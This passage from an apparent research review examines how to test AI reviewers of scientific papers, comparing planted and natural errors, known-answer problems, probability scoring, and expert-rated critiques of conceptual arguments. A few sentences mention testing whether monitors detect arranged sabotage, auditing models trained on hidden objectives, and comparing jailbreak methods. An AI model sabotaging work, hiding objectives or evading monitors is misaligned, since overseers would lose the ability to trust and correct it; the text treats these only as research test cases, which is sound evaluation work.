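A direct comparison gives a less encouraging result. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues tested four review systems on 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 AI papers, and on the withdrawn papers collected by Zhang and Abernethy. Their system, MLR, reads a paper in three passes before writing a review. It detected more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system.

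On the withdrawn papers, MLR's review matched the authors' stated error exactly in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% counting reviews that raised a similar problem. The other three systems scored 2.4% to 9.0% on exact matches and 5.2% to 18.5% on similar problems. Teo and colleagues report that all four systems did worse on the real errors than on the planted ones.

MLR came first in both tests, scoring about four times as high as the next best system on planted flaws but less than twice as high on natural errors. Someone who relied on the planted test would have picked the right system but expected far too much of it.

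Part of the drop probably comes from differences between the two tests other than who made the errors. The planted contradictions were in AI papers, which the review systems were designed for, while the withdrawn papers are mostly theoretical mathematics and physics. MLR reads at most ten pages of main text, and the median withdrawn paper in the test set has 14 pages, so some of the errors may have been on pages it did not read. The authors' comments are also hard to match. In one case, the authors withdrew a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9. MLR objected that the paper did not convincingly establish Lemma 9, but the judge did not accept this as an exact match.

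The instructions also seem to matter a great deal. When asked only to list the most serious errors, o3 had found about half of the stated errors in the same set of papers, three times MLR's exact-match rate. MLR uses Claude Sonnet 4, a model of similar age, but has to write a full conference review with strengths, weaknesses and a score. Some of the errors may not have belonged in such a review, as happened with *ProReviewer*.

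Some planted contradictions may also have been easier to find because they did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. Human raters judged this to be true of 34% of the 50 they examined. A system can notice such a sentence without understanding the argument. Natural errors rarely stand out this way, since the authors wrote the surrounding text believing that the mistaken step was right.

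### Whether planted errors and acceptance decisions rank systems alike

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* compares reviewers on planted errors and, separately, on how well their comments track the reception of real papers. For the planted test, Nguyen and colleagues took 74 recent papers from eight arXiv subject classes: computational complexity, machine learning, econometrics, experimental high-energy physics, mathematics, atomic physics, genomics and applied statistics. A program marked equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs that could hold an error. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected edits that looked like typos or did not contradict anything specific. The remaining 3,365 errors were small changes to equations, false claims, faulty reasoning in proofs, and flawed experimental design or analysis.

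One of the researchers checked 40 of the errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors, and five ambiguous. A few were malformed, such as a number with two exponents. The Wilson interval for the valid share is 68 to 91%, so up to about a third of the benchmark's errors may be invalid or ambiguous.

The best configuration, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors in a subset of 24 papers. OpenAIReview is an open-source system, unconnected with the company OpenAI, that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. It caught 85% of the experimental errors and 83% of the false claims but only 47% of the changes to equations. The audit found that some of the planted errors were not clearly valid, and if OpenAIReview missed all of those, it caught about 87% of the valid ones. However, Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the errors and judged whether the reviews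 had caught them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may write the kinds of mistakes that models notice, in which case the detection rate would be lower for errors that experts care about.

The second test used papers submitted to two machine learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. Nguyen and colleagues formed groups of strong and weak papers in four ways, based on citations, conference decisions, reviewers' scores, and a combination of these. Across all pairs of one strong and one weak paper, they counted how often a system made more comments on the weak one. A system whose number of comments was unrelated to quality would score 50%.

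| System and model | Planted errors caught | More comments on the weaker paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 72% | 83% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% | 74% |
| Single prompt, GPT-5.5 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenAIReview, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56% | 60% |
| OpenAIReview, Grok 4.1 Fast | 53% | 80% |
| Single prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31% | 80% |
| Reviewer3 | 27% | 80% |
| 'coarse, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 60% |

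The same configuration leads in both columns, but the order below it changes a lot. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught about a quarter of the planted errors yet did almost as well as the leader on the second test. It also came last in Litvak's test, so it did poorly on two separate sets of planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues don't report a correlation between their two tests, but their results for the 17 configurations that took both give a rank correlation of about 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With so few configurations, chance alone could easily produce a value that high.

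This disagreement is only weak evidence against planted errors, because the second test has serious problems of its own. It counts comments without checking whether they are right. Citations and acceptance also depend on novelty and topic, and a dull paper with no errors may be rejected. The models may also have known which papers became famous, since the most cited ones from 2021 and 2022 are very likely in their training data. A team that wants to find errors should give the planted test more weight. The second test still shows that a system can react to something about a paper's quality while missing most of the errors planted in it.

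### Flags that people checked

People can directly measure a reviewer's precision on natural flaws by checking its flags on unaltered papers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Err Is Human* for a checker built on GPT-5. One instance of the model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or contradictory numbers, and a second tries to remove false flags. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published AI papers.

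The researchers sampled 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, and examined all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most of these mistakes were fairly minor, but the researchers considered 86 potentially substantive. One paper, for instance, gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

This result casts doubt on SPOT's precision of 6.1%. Son and colleagues counted every flag outside their list as false, because their case studies suggested that the models seldom found real errors missing from it. But if published papers contain several small mistakes each, a list with one error for most papers will omit many. The models and fields differed, so some of the gap is probably real. Still, precision measured against a list of known natural errors can be much too low.

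Bianchi and colleagues had to go back to planted errors to measure the detection rate. They planted 90 errors across 15 copies of five papers that members of the team had co-authored, and the checker found 60.0% of them. The researchers thus knew the checker's precision on natural flaws, but its detection rate only on planted ones. Measuring its detection rate on natural flaws would require a complete list of the mistakes in some papers, which nobody had.

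Kim and colleagues asked their 45 scientists to judge whether each criticism of the *Nature*-family papers was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a composite of the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers raised more incorrect criticisms than that human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

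The study covers judgements about methods and evidence, which Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out, so it is closer to what a safety team needs. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from three weaknesses: not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, and treating minor issues as serious. Tests with planted contradictions reveal little about the first weakness, because a reviewer can find a contradiction without knowing which methods a subfield accepts.

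Kim and colleagues also compared public review tools by how often their criticisms were correct, significant and well supported. Their own tool scored 95.5%, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer 59.8% and OpenAIReview 57.6%. OpenAIReview had been the best at finding planted errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. The two teams may have run it on different models, and each team's preferred tool came first in its own test. But a tool can detect a high share of planted errors and still make many weak comments. In a public trial of OpenAIReview, users disliked 283 comments and liked 407, and a model classed 38.5% of the disliked comments as false flags.

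None of these studies shows what share of the natural flaws the reviewers missed. Kim and colleagues come closest, by treating the human reviews as a partial list of those flaws. One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a human review, about as many as a second human reviewer did (25.8%). Both figures are low, and neither accounts for flaws that all the reviewers missed.

Reviewing papers before anyone else has read them avoids the bias towards errors that somebody already caught. Google offered PAT to authors about to submit to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, or ICML, a machine learning conference. Of the 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 11.6% said that PAT had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. Among 733 ICML authors, the figure was 35.4%. These errors arose naturally, and the people best placed to judge them confirmed them. But Jayaram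 and colleagues heard only from authors who chose to answer, and authors cannot report errors that neither they nor PAT noticed.

### Two comparisons from software

Software researchers have compared artificial and real faults more thoroughly. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a deleted statement or a reversed comparison. They collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs and examined whether sets of tests that detect more mutants also detect more real faults.

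"Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?" found a significant correlation between how well tests detect mutants, which are copies of a program with one small planted change, and how well they detect real faults. The correlation held even after allowing for how much of the program each set of tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also exposed more of the ordinary mutants than tests that missed it. Some of the remaining faults involved a wrong or oversimplified algorithm, which no single small change can imitate.

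This is good evidence that artificial faults can stand in for many real ones, but the analogy with research review fails in at least two ways. First, a test either passes or fails on a faulty program, whereas someone has to judge whether a reviewer's vague comment counts as catching a flaw. Second, many serious research flaws are more like wrong algorithms than small slips, because an experiment that can't answer its question usually differs by more than one edit from one that can.

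In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe CriticGPT, a language model that writes critiques of code. To train it, they paid people to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. They then tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that people had caught earlier.

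On code with natural bugs, human raters preferred critiques written by models to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and the models also caught more bugs. This suggests that what CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs carried over to natural ones. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

CriticGPT is closer to an AI reviewer of research than software tests are, because it has to explain problems in words. But the natural bugs were again ones that people had already noticed. Someone who doubts a critique of code can also run the code, but there is no equivalent way to check whether the conclusion of a safety argument follows. The result supports the idea that performance on planted flaws carries over to natural ones when the errors are clear-cut and the work is fairly short. It supports this much less for long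 papers whose flaws lie in the interpretation.

### Weighting detection rates by how common each flaw is

Detection rates for planted and natural flaws differ partly because testers rarely plant flaws in the same proportions as authors make them. In principle, this is easy to correct by reweighting. The tester measures the detection rate for each type of flaw separately, multiplies it by that type's share of the natural flaws, and adds up the results.

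Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted algebra mistakes and 20% of planted unsupported conclusions. A tester who planted equal numbers of each would report a detection rate of 50%. If only a quarter of the natural flaws in a team's papers are algebra mistakes, and the rest are unsupported conclusions, the team should expect

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%.

Detection rates can differ enough between types of error for the mix to matter. The best configuration tested by Nguyen and colleagues caught 47% of changes to equations and 85% of experimental errors, so its overall rate could be anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix. The ranking of systems may change less, since Xi and colleagues report that their ranking of models was fairly consistent across types of error. In one exception, GPT-5.5 with a single prompt beat OpenAIReview by 79% to 62% on mathematics papers, though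 there were only three of them.

Finding each error type's share of the natural errors is the hard part. The team could use the reviewer's own confirmed flags, but those over-represent the types it detects well. Out of 25 natural algebra mistakes and 75 unsupported conclusions, the reviewer in the example would find 20 and 15. Algebra mistakes would make up 57% of its finds, and weighting by that share would give an overall detection rate of 54% instead of the correct 35%. Dividing each type's count by its detection rate before calculating the shares, as in the seeding estimate, avoids this bias.

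The correction can also make very little difference. The checker used by Bianchi and colleagues classed 54% of its flags as mistakes in mathematics, 31% in text, 9% in tables or figures and 5% in cross-references. Its detection rates for planted errors of these types ranged only from 54 to 67%. If the flags are equally precise in each category, reweighting therefore changes the overall rate from 60% to about 62%. These categories record where in the paper a mistake occurs, which evidently has little to do with how hard it is to find. Grouping mistakes by the kind of reasoning needed to spot them would probably change the rate more.

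A collection such as SPOT is an even riskier source of weights. Flawed experimental setups make up two of its 91 errors, so a team that borrowed its proportions would give them a weight of about 2%. If the team were testing a reviewer of alignment experiments, the flaws that matter most would then barely affect its score. Reweighting also can't correct for differences between planted and natural flaws of the same type. For example, if planted contradictions are easier to find than natural ones because they read oddly, changing the weight given to contradictions won't make them a better match for natural ones.

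The method fails completely for a type of flaw that no reviewer catches. Suppose 25 disclosures are also missing from the papers in the example, and the reviewer catches none of these omissions. It still reports 20 algebra mistakes and 15 unsupported conclusions, so the team still calculates a detection rate of 35%. The true rate is 35 out of 125, or 28%. Planting omissions like these would show that the reviewer overlooks them but, as Litvak notes of his own estimate, not how common they are.

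Specialists could supply the missing number by reading a random sample of papers and counting every flaw they find, without seeing the AI reviewer's reports. They would count missing disclosures if they know to look for them. If they overlook a type of flaw that the AI reviewer also misses, that type gets a weight of zero, and the calculated detection rate will be too high by an unknown amount.

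## Testing the reviewer on research questions with established answers

Tests with planted flaws or confirmed natural ones depend on a list of flaws that somebody has noticed. A known-answer problem needs no such list, because the tester leaves the work unchanged and knows from an outside source whether its conclusion is right. Suppose a paper argues that a training method makes models more honest, and a later, much larger experiment finds that it does not. The tester gives the reviewer the paper without the later result and asks how likely the conclusion is to be true. The reviewer can be right even if nobody has worked out where the paper went wrong, so the test can cover kinds of flaw that no tester has thought of planting. However, a verdict is much easier to get right by accident than a specific criticism, so most of the work in designing such a test goes into ruling out accidentally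 correct verdicts.

### Where the answers come from

Proof and calculation give the most certain answers. Abram recommends problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify, such as finding a counterexample. A program can generate many such problems at any difficulty. But few alignment questions can be answered by calculation.

Replication offers far more test cases, since thousands of papers report results that someone could try to reproduce. But many papers contain errors, as Abram points out, so a tester who treats the published result as the answer will penalise a reviewer for correctly disputing it. A failed replication doesn't settle the question either, because the second team may have changed something that mattered. Cases where several large replications agree are the most reliable.

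A tester can also use experiments whose results appeared after the reviewer's training data ended. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), domain experts turned recent physics, biology and chemistry papers into 405 questions that describe an experiment and ask for its outcome. This took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000, or about $830 per question.

Finally, experts can mark the errors in worked solutions to questions whose answers are known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of this kind. Some of the errors are planted and others are mistakes a model made by itself.

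| Dataset | Questions | Source of the flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 corrupted experts' solutions, and the researchers reviewed the results |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 in graduate-level science | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 in medicine, mostly ones GPT-4 got wrong | GPT-4's own answers, assessed by clinicians |
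| CELS | 113 in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | Model-written arguments for both answers, marked sentence by sentence |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put bugs in half of the programs and argued for and against each program |

Even an official answer may be wrong or disputed. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who worked on the question chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or practice differed between Britain and the United States, so they left these questions out of their results. A tester should have a second expert answer each question independently before counting a disagreement with the key against the reviewer.

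### Keeping the answer from the reviewer

As with planted flaws, the tester needs material newer than the reviewer's training data and has to restrict web search. The tester should date each question by the first public trace of its result rather than by the paper's publication date, which may be months later. Abram points out that information about a paper also spreads through forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks.

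The safest test questions are those whose answers do not exist yet. In *rTaste* (2026), a research agent proposes five small experiments, sets a success threshold for each, and, before any of them runs, forecasts whether each result will meet its threshold. A safety team could similarly record its reviewer's forecast for every experiment the team is about to run.

The tester has to replace the questions as newer models train on the answers, but papers from different months differ in topic and difficulty. To measure how much of a change in score comes from the questions, the tester can run one unchanged reviewer on the old and new sets, using only papers published after that reviewer's training cutoff.

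Testers can also bias the result by dropping awkward questions after seeing how models answer them. To prevent this, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a benchmark on predicting how language-model training runs turn out, froze its main test sets before evaluating any model and recorded content hashes, short codes that change if anyone edits the files.

After fixing the questions and hiding the outcomes, the tester asks the reviewer for the probability that the conclusion is true and the main reason for that judgement. The request should not hint at the answer. Abram notes that telling a system to find the error in a paper reveals that there is one, whereas a system asked to review the paper must first decide whether to object at all.

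### Scoring the probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each conclusion, the tester squares the difference between the reviewer's probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). The score is the average of these squares across all conclusions, and lower scores are better.

| Probability given | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | true (1) | 0.04 |
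| 0.6 | false (0) | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | false (0) | 0.09 |
| | **Average** | **0.125** |

A reviewer that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Most of this reviewer's penalty comes from the false conclusion to which it gave a probability of 0.6.

The Brier score gives a reviewer no reason to exaggerate. If it believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

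which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The comparison with 0.25 is fair only if about half of the conclusions are true. If 80% are true, a reviewer that answers 0.8 every time scores 0.16 without judging anything, so the comparison should be with 0.16.

A reviewer can be good at telling true conclusions from false ones and still have a poor Brier score. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models published experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol would rate a random true hypothesis above a random false one about 74% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. Yet neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Similarly, a reviewer that gave the four conclusions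 in the table probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 would rank them perfectly but have a Brier score of 0.29.

A tester can correct probabilities that are consistently too low. Igoe and colleagues fitted a correction on hypotheses with known answers and brought the models' probabilities much closer to the true frequencies without changing how the hypotheses were ranked. Poor ranking is harder to fix. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities remained sensible overall, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

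Two forecasters with the same accuracy can also differ in how well their confidence shows which of their answers to trust. On SciPredict, models got 14 to 26% of the answers right and human experts about 20%. Both also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

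### When the reviewer already believes the right answer

The most serious problem with known-answer tests is that a reviewer may reject a false paper without finding anything wrong with it. A physicist can dismiss a design for a perpetual motion machine without knowing which part fails. Similarly, an AI reviewer can dismiss a paper claiming that a training method works because it has learned from other research that the method doesn't. It would get full marks for the verdict, but it would have no such knowledge to rely on when reviewing a paper on a new question.

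Recchia and colleagues scored the verdict and the explanation separately. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error experts had marked in only 41%. Nearly half of its rejections therefore missed that error. o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions and identified the error in 62%, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones, so much of its success at rejecting flawed solutions came from a general tendency to reject.

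These figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because even a model given the correct and flawed solutions side by side, labelled as such, identified the same first error as the experts only 74% of the time. All of the models date from early 2025 or earlier. But the flawed science solutions also end in wrong answers, so a model can solve the problem itself and compare the final answers.

That shortcut doesn't help when a bad argument reaches the right conclusion. Some arguments in the programming dataset give the right verdict on whether a program works but the wrong explanation. The best model identified the problem in 24% of these, and human experts in 26%. When the verdict was wrong too, the best models and the experts each identified the problem in about 60% of arguments. The low expert figure suggests that people often disagree about what is wrong with an argument that reaches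 the right verdict, so a score near 100% is unrealistic for a reviewer.

The remedy is to include all four combinations of a true or false conclusion with a sound or faulty argument. Here, a "sound" argument is one with no identifiable fault, given the evidence its authors had.

| Conclusion | Argument | Good review | Failure and what it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | Reports no serious flaw | Rejects the argument: the reviewer objects too readily |
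| True | Faulty | Names the fault, even if it thinks the conclusion is true | Passes the argument: the reviewer judges reasoning by where it ends up |
| False | Sound | Reports no flaw but leaves room for doubt about the conclusion | Invents a flaw: the reviewer argues backwards from what it believes |
| False | Faulty | Names the fault | Accepts the paper: the reviewer missed the fault. Rejects it for another reason: the reviewer may have known the answer already |

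In mathematics, true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion. But a careful experiment with a small sample can support a false conclusion by chance, and only a larger experiment will reveal this.

Suppose a reviewer knows the right conclusion 90% of the time but never reads the argument, and calls an argument sound whenever it believes the conclusion. If the test has only sound arguments for true conclusions and faulty arguments for false ones, the reviewer judges 90% of the arguments correctly. On the other two combinations, it gets only 10% right. With equal numbers of all four, it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

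Models that check proofs tend to accept faulty arguments for true conclusions, so these arguments deserve particular attention. *Hard2Verify* (2025) describes a proof for an olympiad problem that made a general claim but established it for only one input. A fairly strong open-source model accepted the step, while human annotators rejected it. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), one component checks the final answer and another checks the reasoning. The researchers examined 17 solutions on which this system disagreed with GPT-5.4. The reasoning check had accepted ten of them even though they left out an important step.

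The tester needs separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument. The standard prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) calls for a single verdict, which is "correct" only if the solution's logic and final answer are both right. This is reasonable for marking, but "incorrect" could then mean either that the answer is wrong or that the answer is right but the argument has a gap.

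Asking the reviewer for a probability before it sees the paper also helps. If it gives the conclusion a 5% chance both before and after reading, the paper did not contribute to its rejection. Igoe and colleagues use the change in log-odds to measure how much each piece of evidence changes a model's estimate. The odds are the probability of being true divided by the probability of being false, so a fall from 50% to 20% cuts them from 1 to 0.25. The models they tested generally changed their estimates in the right direction, but often by too much, and the order of the evidence affected their final estimates.

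### A decision theory test near its ceiling

Some conceptual subjects contain questions with definite answers. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that one. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice with the higher expected payoff, given that the agent makes it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. We can therefore calculate what the theory recommends, but not whether its recommendation is rational, which decision theorists disagree about.

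DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, separates questions that have correct answers from questions about attitudes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the index's three tests. Its 407 scored questions are multiple-choice and cover situations in which others can predict an agent's behaviour or the agent interacts with near copies of itself. Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of them, and Cooper independently validated them all. Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and are not scored because they have no objectively correct answer.

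According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40%, and the benchmark's creators believe the highest achievable score is at or near 100%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had answered 98% of the questions correctly, missing about eight. The Wilson interval for that score is 96 to 99%, so the test can no longer separate the leading models. Cooper and colleagues plan to retire saturated tests from their index.

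Such a test is still useful for screening. A reviewer that scores 85% lacks knowledge that the best models have, and a team should not use it on papers about decision theory. The test is also easy to rerun, and a sudden drop in score after an update or a prompt change would be a sign that something has gone wrong. But a high score shows only that the reviewer can choose the right answers, and the reviewer may still accept a bad argument for one of them.

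DTBench's questions could help test for this. A tester could write one sound and one faulty argument for the correct answer to each question and ask the model to judge them. The near-perfect score is an advantage here, because the model almost always knows the answer, so when it misjudges an argument, the cause is probably something else.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work better

Machine learning conferences supply many more known-answer problems. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models summaries of two methods, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, because results in different papers may reflect different settings. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method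 that did better on most of them. Student annotators checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

At least one method in every test pair appeared after June 2024, the researchers' cutoff date for GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned that model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for papers from before the cutoff. It picked the winner in 77% of test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9%, and o3 did about as well or slightly better.

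Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but this depends on the kind of guessing. Each model saw every pair in both orders and was scored correct only if it named the winner both times. A model that picked a winner at random and kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%, while one that guessed again each time would score 25%.

Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, judged 45 of the pairs as a human baseline. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The Wilson intervals are 35 to 63% and 50 to 77%, so the test is too small to show how large the system's lead is. The best researchers on each topic, chosen with hindsight, were right on 27 pairs in total, two fewer than the system.

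The strongest check for contamination used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, so the system could not have memorized the results. It was right on 21 pairs (63.6%), but the confidence interval of 47 to 78% includes chance (50%). Each pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so always choosing the baseline might score higher than guessing at random.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system used surface features of the ideas as shortcuts. They had a language model propose such features, including how specialised an idea was, and tested 289 of them. The system's average accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% on the rest. It probably relies on these features to some extent, but they cannot explain most of its success.

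For an AI reviewer, the more important result is that the system became less accurate when it was also trained on its own written reasoning. Its accuracy was then 48%, compared with 77% when it learned from the winners alone. The more accurate version therefore gives a prediction without an argument that anyone can check, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is a black box. A score like this shows that the system can forecast results, which could help a team decide what to try first, but it does not show that the system can find the flaw in a paper.

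Later work has narrowed this gap. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% when it gave only an answer and 71.35% when it explained its choice first, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, the methods in a pair can come from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided. The main test set also covers the same dates as the training set, so the models may have already seen some of the results. Partly to address this, the researchers added 705 pairs from 2024 onwards, in other fields.

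Such comparisons are still difficult for general models. On a test of research and engineering choices in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), the best general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly in both orders of presenting the options 59.7% of the time. *TasteVal* (2026) uses a harder baseline than chance. It has models predict an experiment's score and compares them with a rule that repeats the previous experiment's score. Models had closed half of the gap between that rule's error and the error that no forecaster could avoid.

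### Which alignment questions have answers

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest to what a safety team would ask. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on given data will produce a particular failure, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 types of failure. It reports that frontier models are "not naturally good" at predicting these failures. The questions are far from independent because each dataset appears in about 150 of them on average.

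Other alignment questions have answers. Researchers can find out by experiment which of two jailbreaks works more often, or whether a monitor detects sabotage they arranged. If they train a model to pursue a hidden objective, they know what an audit should find.

People could settle these questions because the models existed, the outcome was measurable, and the experiment was affordable. Many open questions fail to meet at least one of these conditions. For example, nobody can yet test whether a safety method will work on a model far more capable than any that exists. Cooper and colleagues say that much of the work on reducing AI risk is like this. A collection of settled questions therefore leaves out the cases where a team most needs a reviewer's judgement.

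Testing on settled questions could make a reviewer look better or worse than it would be on open ones. Settled questions often have many precedents, while an open question may have none, and fine-tuning on precedents raised the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system by 25 percentage points. But the result of an experiment can depend on details that no argument would reveal, as the SciPredict experts' 5% accuracy on the least predictable outcomes suggests. A reviewer could do badly on such questions and still be good at judging arguments.

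The best substitutes are probably questions that researchers argued about for years before a proof or experiment settled them. The tester can give the reviewer the arguments made before the result. But most such disputes ended long before the reviewer's training cutoff, so a team would have to collect usable questions one at a time as new results appear.

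## Testing judgement of arguments where no answer is agreed

A safety team may want its AI reviewer to assess an argument about whether an AI system is conscious, or about whether a safety method will still work on models far more capable than today's. These are conceptual questions, so the tester has no established answer to withhold. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses expert ratings instead. Experts read a position on such a question and rate how good a critique of it is. A model rates the same critique, and its score measures how closely it agrees with the experts, not whether it is right about the question.

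This kind of test only makes sense if people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most good overall. Suppose Alice proposes it and Bob raises two objections. The first is that it clashes with our intuitions about cases like the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one. The second is that it has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. We may never know whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides can agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to dispute.

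They also claim that arguments are easier to judge in context. If Alice had limited her theory to finite cases, the objection about infinity would be almost irrelevant. If she had already discussed the trolley problem, Bob would need to do more than mention it.

Cooper and colleagues point out that few big philosophical debates have ever been settled, but that both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments. However, agreeing that an argument is important is easier than agreeing on how strong it is, and rating arguments requires agreement on their strength.

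Their last thesis is that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. In philosophy, there seems to be no other way to reach one. But someone could rate every argument correctly and still weigh them badly against each other, and ratings of single critiques would not reveal this.

### Positions, critiques and ratings

The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), covers topics including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. It has grown since the paper, so results from different dates may be based on different material.

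| | Paper, September 2025 | Release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

Most of the positions in the 2025 edition came from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, and others came from philosophy coursework or language models. Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult critiques, the researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them, and picked from those with conflicting ratings. They also included some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly.

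The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the expert judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it has no bearing on the position |
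| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The overall rating starts from the product of strength and centrality, which is the proportion by which the critique should lower a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose someone argues that Z is 75% likely because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would establish Z. Refuting X would lower the probability of Z by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The probability of Z then falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

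Experts often disagree about how to divide a critique's merit between strength and centrality. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore never score a model on strength or centrality alone.

The rubric also deals with the vague comments that make planted-flaw tests hard to score. A critique should generally get a strength of zero if it says only that the position fails to justify its claims, or only that most philosophers disagree.

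### The is/ought example

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports what somebody believes, so a person who thought nobody has any moral obligations could accept it without contradiction. One plausible but mistaken critique is that this premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

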